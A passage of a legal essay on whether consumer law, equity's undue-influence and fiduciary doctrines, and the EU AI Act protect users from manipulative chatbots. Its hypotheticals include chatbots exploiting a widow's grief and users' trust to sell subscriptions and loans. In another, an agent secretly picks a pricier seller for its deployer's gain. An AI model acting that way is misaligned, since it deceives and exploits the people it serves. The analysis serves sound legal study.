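Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, objects that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable", and worries that children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills will get less attention. Helberger and colleagues had already replied that a shared disposition does not make everyone equally vulnerable, so the law can still distinguish degrees of risk. This answers the logical objection, but in practice evaluators gain nothing by changing standards if the vulnerable group is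 the whole population, because its average member is then the average user.

Digital vulnerability therefore works better as a reason to restrict certain designs than as a description of the consumer in a test. Some of its proponents now use it mainly this way. In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act: Why we need an ambitious DFA*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) want the law to treat exploiting digital vulnerability as a breach of "digital professional diligence" and to ban particular manipulative and addictive designs for users of all ages. Legislators could still keep special protection for children.

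Goanta also argues that duties that vary from one user to another would undermine legal certainty, because a company couldn't know what compliance requires and lower courts in different countries would reach different answers. Goanta considers profiling too inaccurate to justify legal consequences for individuals, too. These are good arguments against a standard tailored to each person, but weaker ones against section 247, which still uses groups and averages, so a company can decide in advance how its chatbot should treat recently bereaved users. Goanta would rather start from the average consumer as the Court of Justice reinterpreted it in *Compass Banca*. That standard would help with biases most people share, but not much with mania or grief.

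*The DFA Vulnerability Paradox*, published by the data policy think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) six months before the Commission's proposal, makes the privacy objection. A company that must avoid exploiting vulnerable people has a reason to find out who they are, and to keep checking, because illness, addiction and money troubles come and go. It would then be collecting or inferring sensitive information such as health data, which EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing. The Court of Justice has extended that protection to data from which someone could infer facts about a person's health.

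This is a serious problem for an online shop that knows little about its visitors, but less so for a chatbot whose user has just mentioned her husband's death. The chatbot needs no further data to leave the subscription out of its next reply. Storing "bereaved" in her profile, or passing it to advertisers, would be more serious. The company can also avoid sorting its users by changing what the chatbot does for everyone. The Centre itself recommends rules about conduct, such as clearer limits on manipulative interfaces and "exploitative engagement loops", which is surprisingly close to what Albert, Sax and Helberger want.

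But the less a company knows about its users, the more careful it has to be with all of them, which invites the charge of paternalism. Replika's adult users lost something they valued because of a concern about children. Similarly, a chatbot that refused to discuss loans with anyone who might be in debt would fail people who need to compare loans. Arnold and Schneider's shoppers usually resisted minor nudges by filtering search results heavily, delaying purchases and reusing vouchers. These tactics did not help against designs that made it difficult to cancel a newsletter or delete an account. Arnold and Schneider suggest tolerating harmless, reversible nudges and keeping the strict rules for lock-ins and for high-stakes manipulation that people cannot undo.

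The strength of the paternalism objection depends on what the provider takes away. No user is worse off if a chatbot stops inventing deadlines, so the provider can remove that tactic for everyone, even if only a few people would have fallen for it. The objection is much stronger where protection means withholding information or a service that a competent adult has asked for. In those cases the provider has better reason to adjust the chatbot's behaviour to what each user has said, even if that means some loss of privacy.

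### What a provider can foresee

Article 5(3) covers only foreseeable effects, so traders are not responsible for every odd reaction. Ondrejová, following the Commission's guidance, explains that traders only have to take reasonable measures, because some people will misunderstand even an honest practice. The trader need not have targeted the vulnerable group. The test is also objective. The CMA's guidance on the British version confirms that it covers effects the trader did not foresee but could reasonably have been expected to.

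With ordinary advertising, the product often reveals who is at risk. In *Buet*, a 1989 case that Ondrejová discusses, the Court of Justice found that people trying to catch up on their education were particularly vulnerable to sellers of educational material who promised better job prospects. A seller could foresee this without knowing anything about an individual customer. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has no such clue, because almost anyone might use it. The provider does know that, among millions of users, some must be bereaved, manic or twelve years old. But if that were enough, every vulnerability would be foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. A court would more plausibly ask about the particular practice, for instance whether the provider should have realised that an offer to remember everything would especially appeal to grieving people.

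The provider's position is much weaker once the user has disclosed a vulnerability. Suppose the widow writes that her husband died on Tuesday, and the chatbot replies that with a subscription it could keep her memories of him safe. The provider can hardly defend itself by saying that no employee read her message, because that doesn't matter under an objective test, and its own system used the message to make the sale.

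The man in the manic episode has disclosed nothing so directly. He has sent messages through three nights, his business plan keeps growing, and he wants to spend his savings on it. A model may be able to recognise this pattern, but a novelist drafting a manic character could produce much the same text. What a court can reasonably expect of the provider should therefore depend on how the provider would act on a doubtful inference. Even weak signs could justify holding back a sales message, because a mistake would lose the provider only one sale. Locking the man's account or alerting his family would need far better evidence.

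Under the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices, exploiting a consumer's misfortune counts as a factor only if the misfortune is one "of which the trader is aware". The directive doesn't settle whether a company is aware of something that only its chatbot has processed. Britain has mostly avoided this problem. According to the CMA's technical note, a finding that a trader exploited a vulnerable consumer no longer depends on how grave the misfortune was or on whether the trader knew it might affect the consumer.

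Preventing a system from looking for signs of vulnerability would be a poor defence for its provider, since a court considers what the provider could have foreseen and not only what it chose to find out. According to the CMA's guidance, traders will be better placed to comply if they have processes for considering vulnerable groups and can produce evidence of those processes.

Companies involved in the same conversation also differ in what they can foresee. The lender that deploys the budgeting chatbot can see a user's missed payments in its own records, while the developer of the underlying model may know only that lenders use it.

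## The relationship-of-trust standard

The third user of the lender's budgeting chatbot is neither poor nor lonely, and takes out the loan because the chatbot's advice has seemed sound for a year. Consumer law offers this user little protection, because the average consumer would probably have checked the rate first and nothing about the user's age, health or circumstances puts them in a vulnerable group. A court in England, Australia or another common-law country could still ask how the lender came to sell its most profitable loan to someone who relied on the lender for guidance.

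### *Allcard v Skinner*

The best-known case on undue influence, *Allcard v Skinner*, concerns a religious order. Allen (2022) recounts that a clergyman introduced Miss Allcard to an Anglican sisterhood in 1868, when she was 26 and her wealthy father had just died. She joined, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. She made her largest gifts to the Mother Superior, in money and railway stock, between 1871 and 1874. She left in 1879, and in 1885 she sued to recover £10,171, which Allen puts at about £1.35 million in 2020 prices.

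Miss Allcard was hardly credulous. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the trial had shown her to be "unusually intelligent" and aware of exactly what she had done. The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, found no undue influence and gave weight to the advice of her brother, a barrister.

The Court of Appeal, which had to consider only two gifts of railway stock, disagreed. Its judges accepted that nobody had pressured her and that the Mother Superior had not used the gifts for personal gain. But Miss Allcard had promised to obey the sisterhood, and its rules stopped her from seeking outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. The judges therefore presumed that influence had produced the gifts, and the Mother Superior could not prove otherwise. Miss Allcard still lost, because she did not sue until six years after leaving.

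The two courts also looked at different moments. Allen criticises Kekewich for focusing on the start of the relationship, when Miss Allcard chose the sisterhood freely. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen looked at her position when she made the gifts. People who download a budgeting app also choose it freely, and many are probably sceptical of it at first. Under Bowen's approach, a court would consider how far the user had come to depend on the chatbot by the night of the loan.

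### Actual and presumed influence

More than a century later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the doctrine in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). In seven of the eight appeals, a wife had given a bank a charge over her share of the family home to secure her husband's debts or those of his company. She later said he had used undue influence to get her signature. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, distinguished two kinds of case.

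Actual undue influence involves overt acts of improper pressure or coercion, which the complainant has to prove. The textbook chapter *Undue influence* (Svantesson, 2022) quotes an English judgment under which the other party must have been able to influence the complainant and have done so, the influence must have been undue, and it must have brought about the transaction. If the lender's chatbot threatened to freeze a user's account unless they signed, a court could treat this as actual undue influence.

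In the other kind of case, usually called presumed undue influence, the opportunity for abuse comes from the relationship. One person trusts another to look after their interests, and the trusted person puts their own interests first, perhaps without doing anything an observer would call pressure. Because such abuse is hard to prove, courts accept indirect evidence of it.

The complainant must first show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained an ascendancy over them. They must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation, meaning that the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it. The judge may then infer that the other party abused their influence. To rebut this inference, that party must produce evidence showing that the complainant made a free and informed decision.

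Without the requirement that a transaction call for an explanation, the doctrine would cover much of everyday life. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence when a child gives a parent a Christmas present or a client agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts doesn't ordinarily call for an explanation, since the business may support the whole family. The more a transaction disadvantages the weaker party, the better the explanation has to be.

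Defendants most often rely on evidence that the complainant took independent advice, but this isn't always enough. Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a 2004 case about a gift, the Court of Appeal required the advice to have freed the giver from that influence.

The trusting user of the budgeting chatbot could probably satisfy the first requirement, because they have relied on it for a year to manage their money. The second depends on the loan. Borrowing at an ordinary rate to replace a broken boiler needs no explanation, but an expensive loan to someone with savings and no obvious need for the money does. The lender would then want evidence that the user had decided freely, for instance that they knew what the lender stood to earn and had compared other loans.

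An evaluator who counts manipulative cues is looking for something close to actual undue influence, and could easily miss the presumed kind.

### Which relationships count

In certain relationships, the law presumes that one party had influence over the other, so the complainant doesn't have to prove trust. The party with influence cannot deny having it, but can still show that they didn't abuse it. Lord Nicholls's examples are parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. The list also includes religious advisers and their followers. Lord Nicholls explained that in these relationships one party acquires influence over someone vulnerable and dependent, from whom people wouldn't normally expect substantial gifts. Spouses are not on the list, because it isn't strange for a wife to give her husband large financial benefits.

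In any other relationship, complainants have to prove the influence from the facts of the case, as in the High Court of Australia's *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936). John Buttress was an illiterate labourer of about 67 whose wife had recently died. In April 1931 he went with Mrs Johnson, a relative of his wife, to her solicitor and gave her his cottage, which was almost all he owned. Nobody gave him independent advice. After his death, his son sued to recover the cottage.

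Mr Justice Dixon noted that Buttress had depended on his wife, then on his stepson, and from about March 1931 increasingly on the Johnsons, who later managed the eviction of his tenants. Dixon concluded that Mrs Johnson had gained a special influence over him within a few weeks, before he gave her the cottage. She therefore had to show that he had made the gift of his own free will, which she was unable to do.

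All five judges decided against her, but not all for the same reason. Justice Starke doubted that there was a special relationship and relied on evidence of unfair pressure. Justice Dixon thought that evidence would not have been enough if the son had been required to prove pressure, so for him the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof.

Unlike Miss Allcard, Buttress was plainly vulnerable. Chief Justice Sir John Latham said that once a relationship of dependence exists, the giver's age and condition are irrelevant to whether the presumption arises. Buttress's illiteracy and odd behaviour mattered mainly as evidence that he needed someone to rely on.

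The standard is harder to apply to commercial relationships. A bank does not normally have this kind of influence over its customers, but Svantesson describes an exception, *Lloyds Bank v Bundy*. A man guaranteed his son's debts to a bank he had long trusted, and the bank did not tell him about the son's financial difficulties. The court presumed undue influence. A lender's chatbot would not normally have such influence either, since customers generally know that lenders want to sell loans. The user would have a stronger case if the lender presented the chatbot as a coach rather than a salesperson.

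### Three neighbouring rules

Courts can also set aside a transaction for unconscionable dealing, which does not require proof of trust. The weaker party must have a special disadvantage, such as illness or a poor command of the language, that seriously affects their ability to look after their own interests. The stronger party must have known about the disadvantage, or had good reason to, and exploited it. The user who is two months behind on the rent might rely on this doctrine, although being short of money is rarely enough by itself. Unconscionable dealing is equity's nearest equivalent to the vulnerable-consumer standard, but it concerns the actual person and not the average member of a group.

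Fiduciary duty is stricter. *The Fiduciary Explanation for Presumed Undue Influence* (Haughey, 2012) describes it as a ban on unauthorised conflicts of interest and unauthorised benefits for anyone who undertakes to act for another person. The only defence is that person's informed consent. It doesn't matter whether the fiduciary meant well or the other person lost anything. An adviser who secretly takes a commission from a lender is therefore liable even if the loan was the best one available.

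Haughey argues that presumed undue influence is an application of fiduciary duty. People who defer to an adviser give that adviser access to their decision-making only to act in their interest, and the adviser must not use this access for personal gain. The House of Lords treated the presumption only as a way of inferring from circumstances that an abuse took place. On Haughey's account, a lender that profits from a user's trust must show that the user gave informed consent. Lord Nicholls would also ask whether the transaction was odd enough to need explaining.

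Undue influence can make a practice aggressive under Article 8 of the UCPD, but this standard is different again, because Article 2(j) requires pressure from a position of power. The factors for assessing it in Article 9 include threatening language and obstacles to leaving a contract. A companion app that repeatedly threatened to delete a user's memories if they cancelled could well meet this definition. A chatbot that once told a user who trusts it "This loan suits you" would not, because it applied no pressure.

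### From information fiduciaries to AI fiduciaries

The idea of holding technology companies to duties of loyalty predates today's chatbots. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) defines an "information fiduciary" as someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who takes on special duties regarding information because of their relationship with another person. In a later restatement, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) argues that people have become dependent on digital businesses that collect their data and use it to predict and control what they do, so the law should treat those businesses as fiduciaries too.

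Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that the harms call for legal intervention but doubt that a fiduciary duty to users is the right kind. This duty could conflict with the duties directors already owe to the company and its shareholders, whose profits may depend on the surveillance it is supposed to protect users from. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal encourages complacency about the power of dominant platforms and distracts from stronger public regulation.

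The proposal never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) attributes this to Balkin's choice to apply it to digital platforms. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation by the person relying on the fiduciary, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Digital platforms have none of these. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and these roles encourage that kind of reliance.

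This is a convincing distinction between a social network and a money coach, but it doesn't fully answer Khan and Pozen's objections. A lender's shareholders also want the chatbot to sell loans. Banks and law firms have owners too and still owe duties to clients, though this works best when the duty is specific enough for managers to follow, such as a ban on recommending a loan because of the commission. The worry about complacency is harder to answer, because a duty of loyalty would change how a dominant chatbot company treats each user without reducing its dominance.

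### Assistants, agents and companions

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, consider whether equity can deal with these services directly. The services use data to personalise their expertise and advice, which can improve people's decisions but might also influence them unduly. Applying the doctrine of undue influence to them is difficult because courts have generally applied it to influence between human beings, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes humans have defined.

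People also rely on assistants, agents and companions in different ways. Haughey uses the legal scholar Robert Flannigan's distinction between deferential and vigilant trust. Someone who trusts deferentially leaves the judgement to another person, perhaps because of that person's expertise or affection. Employers typically trust vigilantly. They expect their staff to be loyal but still monitor them.

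A user who asks an assistant which loan to take and follows its advice is trusting deferentially. So is a person who follows a companion's suggestions because it seems to care. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companions may have more influence because they can adapt to a user's personality and tastes. Svantesson includes emotional dependence among the factors courts should consider when deciding whether a special relationship exists, so a user's affection for a companion could be relevant evidence even if the companion feels nothing in return.

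A user's trust in an agent that acts for them ought to be vigilant, but vigilance is difficult. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user is pleased to have paid under $500 and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Kolt (2026) argues more generally that the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

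People can rely on a machine without trusting it in the legal sense. They rely on calculators, but nobody thinks a calculator has undertaken to look after their interests. Marks therefore proposes that courts examine how the company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The resulting spectrum runs from systems sold for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.

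Suppose two users ask whether to take a loan, one using an app called "your personal money coach" and the other using a coding tool that replies that it can't give financial advice. Only the first company has invited the user to trust it about money. Marks would limit that company's duties to what its chatbot functionally undertook, so it wouldn't owe the duties of a doctor. Within that scope, it would owe loyalty, competent service and confidentiality. The duty of loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance.

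What the system tells users can also create the duty. If the coding tool began telling users that it always put their financial interests first, its deployer could become responsible for a role it never planned. Marks thinks common-law courts can start deciding such cases now, because they have long identified new fiduciary relationships from the facts. They probably can, but a company might then learn that it had this duty only when a judge read the chatbot's transcripts. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes fiduciary duty as a design principle for conversational agents, which would at least make companies think about the chatbot's role before release.

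### Software without a will

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts can judge an AI program's conduct without finding a real intention. This matters for a standard based on trust because it may seem odd to accuse a chatbot, which has no will of its own, of abusing anyone's trust. Courts can treat the program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They can also apply an objective standard, as in negligence, and compare its conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies that use the program remain responsible.

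Ayres and Balkin would require the highest standard of care from a company that uses a program to perform the functions of a fiduciary, because they think nobody should be able to reduce their duties by replacing a human with software. The usual argument for examining a defendant's actual state of mind is that objective standards might restrict human liberty or discourage people from speaking. Ayres and Balkin reject this argument for current AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be discouraged from speaking.

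*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a similar view and treats legal intent as functional. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, it argues that courts have never needed to look inside a defendant's mind, since they infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds.

If undue influence doesn't require wrongdoing, a chatbot's lack of intention is irrelevant. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton based the court's intervention on public policy, not on any wrongful act by the Mother Superior. The Court of Appeal took the same position in 2004, according to *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, Estates Gazette's report of the *Niersmans* case. However, Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge* that undue influence connotes impropriety and means that someone has misused their influence.

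If misuse is necessary, the case is easy when the lender instructed the chatbot to promote one loan. It is harder when the lender merely trained the chatbot to increase revenue and the chatbot learned by itself to recommend that loan to trusting users, because no employee chose to exploit anyone. Ayres and Balkin's approach would cover this case, since a lender that rewards a system for sales can foresee that the system will sell to people who trust it. But as Marks points out, Ayres and Balkin assume that fiduciary standards sometimes apply but don't work out when. Even under their approach, it would still be necessary to prove that a relationship of trust existed.

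Desai (2026) is more sceptical of imposing rules made for humans on software. Desai uses agency law to identify the problems AI agents might cause and computer science to find solutions, and argues that existing software architecture deals with several of these problems, perhaps better than the law disciplines a human agent. Good engineering may well stop an agent from spending more than its user allowed, but it is less likely to help when a chatbot does what its deployer wants and the deployer's interests conflict with the user's.

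### Who benefits from the advice

The chatbot gains nothing from the loan, unlike the nephew who gets his aunt's house. The lender gains, but the user may never have dealt with anyone there. A similar problem arose in *Allcard*, where the Mother Superior's lawyers argued that she had not used her influence for her own benefit. The Court of Appeal still presumed undue influence. Bowen's formulation covers a person who benefits "directly or indirectly".

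A company will also find it hard to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for what it told customers, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. Jones Walker notes that this was a straightforward dispute about misinformation given to a consumer, so it decides nothing about trust. The ruling still makes the lender's best excuse, that the chatbot is to blame, seem weak.

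The deployer may also profit without being the seller. In the $450 purchase, the user's contract is with the shop, but the agent's company chose the shop. English law deals with a similar three-party situation when a husband influences his wife to give a bank a guarantee. Traditionally, the contract could be set aside only if the other party to it knew about the misconduct. For guarantees, the House of Lords extended this rule to banks that ought to have known. A shop that pays for recommendations knows about the payment, but it may not know what the agent told the user or how much the user trusted the agent.

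### Disclaimers

Most chatbot companies could point to terms of service under which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's advice. Marks would not let companies escape fiduciary duties through standard terms, because a company could otherwise cultivate trust and refuse the responsibility that comes with it. The undue influence cases give this some support, because Bowen thought that a court should look at the relationship at the time of the transaction, whereas users accept the terms when they sign up.

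Even a clear, timely warning may not be enough to prevent undue influence. Allen describes a 2002 Australian case in which a Hare Krishna follower gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a Hare Krishna community. They told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching on giving, but she went ahead. The court still found undue influence, although there was no sign that anyone had exploited her. If a warning from the people she trusted did not make her decision free, small print under a chat window is unlikely to make a user's decision free.

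Disclaimers should still carry some weight, because whether a user has placed trust in a system depends partly on what the company and the system tell them. If a general-purpose chatbot declines to recommend financial products and consistently directs users elsewhere, its provider has a good argument that it never accepted the role of adviser. That argument fails if the chatbot says "I'm not a financial adviser" and then recommends a loan by name.

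### Small transactions in large numbers

Miss Allcard gave away a fortune and Buttress gave away his home, but a chatbot is more likely to influence many purchases that are each too small to bring to court. A $20 subscription bought on a companion's recommendation rarely calls for an explanation, any more than a Christmas present does. The overpriced item in *AI Agents and the Law* cost the user $25 more than necessary. The same practice would cost a million users $25 million, but no judge would find the one purchase strange enough to infer an abuse of trust.

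Allen and Haughey would both drop the requirement that the transaction call for an explanation. Allen argues that taking unfair advantage is equally wrong whatever the sum. Dropping it would help users who lost small amounts, but it would also expose everyday gifts and fees to challenge, which Lord Nicholls wanted to avoid. Fiduciary duty handles this problem better because it has no minimum amount. The agent's deal with the seller is a conflict of interest in every purchase it affects, so nobody has to ask whether $25 is suspicious. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. Some legislators have drafted similar rules for chatbots.

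*Etridge* offers a partial answer to the problem of scale. Banks cannot investigate every marriage, and Lord Nicholls thought it undesirable for them to try. The House of Lords therefore set a simple threshold. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical implications, whether or not she trusts him. Banks usually do this by getting written confirmation from a solicitor who has advised her. A similar rule for chatbots could require the deployer to disclose its financial interest and suggest an independent source of advice whenever a chatbot sold as an adviser recommends the deployer's own product.

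Such steps may become a formality. The wives' lawyers told the House of Lords that the existing system of legal advice was a charade, and *Box ticking justice* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the *Etridge* procedure in practice. On a screen, the procedure could become a box that users tick without reading.

The doctrine of undue influence lets a court set aside a transaction, so it offers no remedy when the influence doesn't lead to one. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes a scenario in which a companion chatbot gradually reinforces one ideology until the user's politics become more intolerant. A breach of fiduciary duty doesn't require a transaction, but it does require a conflict of interest or an unauthorised benefit. The chatbot's deployer might meet this requirement if intolerant users spent more time in the app. If the change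 was accidental and nobody profited from it, the duty of loyalty would not cover it, although a duty of care might.

### Users who don't trust the chatbot

Many people treat a lender's chatbot as an advertisement, and a court has no reason to protect trust they never placed in it. This holds even in the listed relationships, such as solicitor and client, where the law presumes influence. Svantesson describes a case in which a solicitor agreed with a client company to take a share of its profits instead of part of the legal fees. The company knew more about commerce and finance than most solicitors do. The court concluded that there was no undue influence because the company had not relied on any trust in the solicitor.

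One solution is to add some chatbots to the list. Courts or legislators could presume influence wherever a company markets a system as an adviser, therapist or companion, and let the company show that a particular user was not relying on it. Users of general-purpose systems would have to prove their trust on the facts, as Buttress's son did. Therapy chatbots fit Lord Nicholls's reasons for the list quite well, since their users may be dependent on them and nobody expects a patient to make large payments to a therapist beyond the fee. A lender's budgeting chatbot is more doubtful, because people expect lenders to offer loans. The presumption would be easier to justify if the lender had advertised the chatbot as impartial.

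Trust may also be easier to prove on the facts with a chatbot than it was in *Johnson v Buttress*, where the judges had to reconstruct a relationship from relatives' conflicting memories. Lord Nicholls thought that what passes between husband and wife in private could not be investigated. A chatbot's logs can record every question a user asked, how often they followed the advice, and whether they had stopped looking for a second opinion before the loan came up.

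## Which consumer current and proposed rules for AI assume

Chatbot logs could make trust easier to prove, but trust plays little part in the EU's rules for AI. These rules mostly adapt the UCPD's average and vulnerable consumer standards, and some also require the influence to be harmful, which the UCPD does not. A few American states have come closer to a standard based on a relationship of trust.

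### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, bans several practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies to both providers and deployers.

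The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban, but do not bind the courts. Material distortion means almost the same in the ban as in the UCPD, so the Commission recommends the UCPD as a source of inspiration and keeps the UCPD's rule that the effect only has to be likely.

The AI Act covers more kinds of decision than consumer law because it also protects people outside commercial settings. The Commission includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, so a chatbot that manipulated a voter could meet this part of the test even though no product was involved. Harm would be difficult to prove, because a changed vote falls outside the Commission's main categories of physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

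The Commission doesn't read the word "purposefully" as requiring an intention to manipulate. A system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or from people who rated them highly when giving feedback. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The ban could therefore cover a lender that rewarded its chatbot for revenue and never told it to exploit anyone. The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

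Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act refers only to "a person or a group of persons", so the European Commission had to decide whose reaction counts. It tells authorities to consider the "average" individual within the targeted group. If that is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised or harms specific vulnerable groups, they may consider specific individuals instead. Chatbots personalise nearly everything they write, so authorities could use this exception most of the time.

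One of the Commission's examples doesn't fit the average-individual standard very well. In it, a chatbot meant to promote a healthy lifestyle exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. The Commission would apply the ban if "certain users" could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, even if the average user would not. This makes sense when the harm is so severe, but it protects people whom the average-consumer standard would leave out.

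### Significant harm

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that consumer law covers. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it lasts and can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Using guilt to sell a $20 subscription would rarely count as significant harm by itself, even if it changed the user's decision.

According to the Commission, a companion app that attracts users by seeming human is not prohibited if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. An app may be prohibited if it makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour.

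The outcome for the lender's chatbot may depend on the borrower's finances. An expensive loan could ruin the user who is two months behind on the rent, which would plausibly count as significant financial harm. The same loan would probably only annoy the user who trusted the chatbot and has savings. Equity protects this second user better than the AI Act does, because a court can apply it without considering whether the loan caused financial ruin.

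The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. The Commission doesn't expect a provider to predict that someone will become depressed because of life events the provider doesn't know about. As under the UCPD, the defence that the harm was unforeseeable would be weak if the user had told the chatbot about those events.

### Listed vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not an appreciable impairment of the person's ability to decide. The Commission explains that the listed vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

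The list produces different results from the UCPD's. Age covers the twelve-year-old who bought the chatbot subscription. Disability may cover the man in the manic episode, but the Commission defines it to include long-term mental impairments, so a chronic condition would fit more easily than a single episode. The widow probably isn't covered, because the Commission excludes situations that anyone may experience, such as loneliness. But Article 5(1)(a) may still protect her if the chatbot used a manipulative technique.

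People in debt are better protected here than under the UCPD, where a court might have to classify them as credulous. The Commission accepts that over-indebtedness, even if temporary, can count as a specific economic situation, and gives the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are desperate for money.

A system does not exploit a vulnerability merely because it affects one group more than others. The Commission wouldn't automatically apply the ban to a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data. It would treat a company as exploiting them if the company knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against them and was likely to cause them significant harm, and did nothing about it. A manipulation evaluation that reports subgroup effects could give a company some of the knowledge that makes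 it responsible. This could encourage companies to measure only the overall effect, and so learn less about the people they are harming.

### Lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by transparency. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system has to explain its objectives and how it works, and give people accurate information that helps them decide for themselves. Consent can make subliminal techniques acceptable, as when someone knowingly uses them to learn a language faster.

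The Commission also considers who benefits, because manipulation often serves the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion aims to benefit both sides. This factor is the closest the guidelines come to the relationship-of-trust standard. If the lender's chatbot tells a user "This loan suits you" without disclosing what the lender earns, it conceals its objective and may serve the lender at the user's expense. But a conflict of interest is only one indication of manipulation, and an authority would still have to establish material distortion and a likelihood of significant harm.

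Few human salespeople would meet the Commission's description of persuasion, since they don't usually explain their objectives. The AI Act's recitals say that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Many ordinary sales messages are not transparent enough to fit the Commission's description but don't meet the conditions for a ban, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that every message is either persuasion or banned manipulation.

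The amendments to the AI Act agreed in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b). They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems and added a ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent.

The ban also allows some research on manipulation. The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Commission specifically permits research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on it to test manipulative versions of a chatbot on its paying customers.

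### The Code of Practice on general-purpose AI

The AI Act also requires companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning risks from the models' capabilities that could affect the EU market or society as a whole. The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps companies comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these companies must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

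The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It puts particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people don't notice or "cannot reasonably detect".

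The Code adopts no legal standard of the person. The phrase "cannot reasonably detect" suggests someone about as observant as the average consumer, but it appears only in an example. The definition also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, which recalls the vulnerable consumer. Neither standard fits the high-stakes decision-makers. A finance minister is likely to be better informed than the average consumer and may have advisers to check a chatbot's claims. The minister is worth protecting because the minister's decisions affect many other people.

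Companies that sign the Code commit to evaluating their models' capabilities, propensities and effects with methods that are at least state of the art. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and need only justify them, so two companies could test the same model on different people, apply different thresholds and both follow the Code.

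The Code can apply before any harm occurs, because companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm in advance. But the harm must be large in scale. The 20 loans that resulted from the lender's message would not count as a systemic risk. If a model had 100 million users and the same proportions held, two million people in debt would take the loan, though the overall effect would still look small.

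Samwald and colleagues mention that companies might consult or survey vulnerable groups for background information. That could help a company notice the problem, but it is one of several optional methods and doesn't require companies to measure the effect on each vulnerable group.

### The dispute over the average consumer

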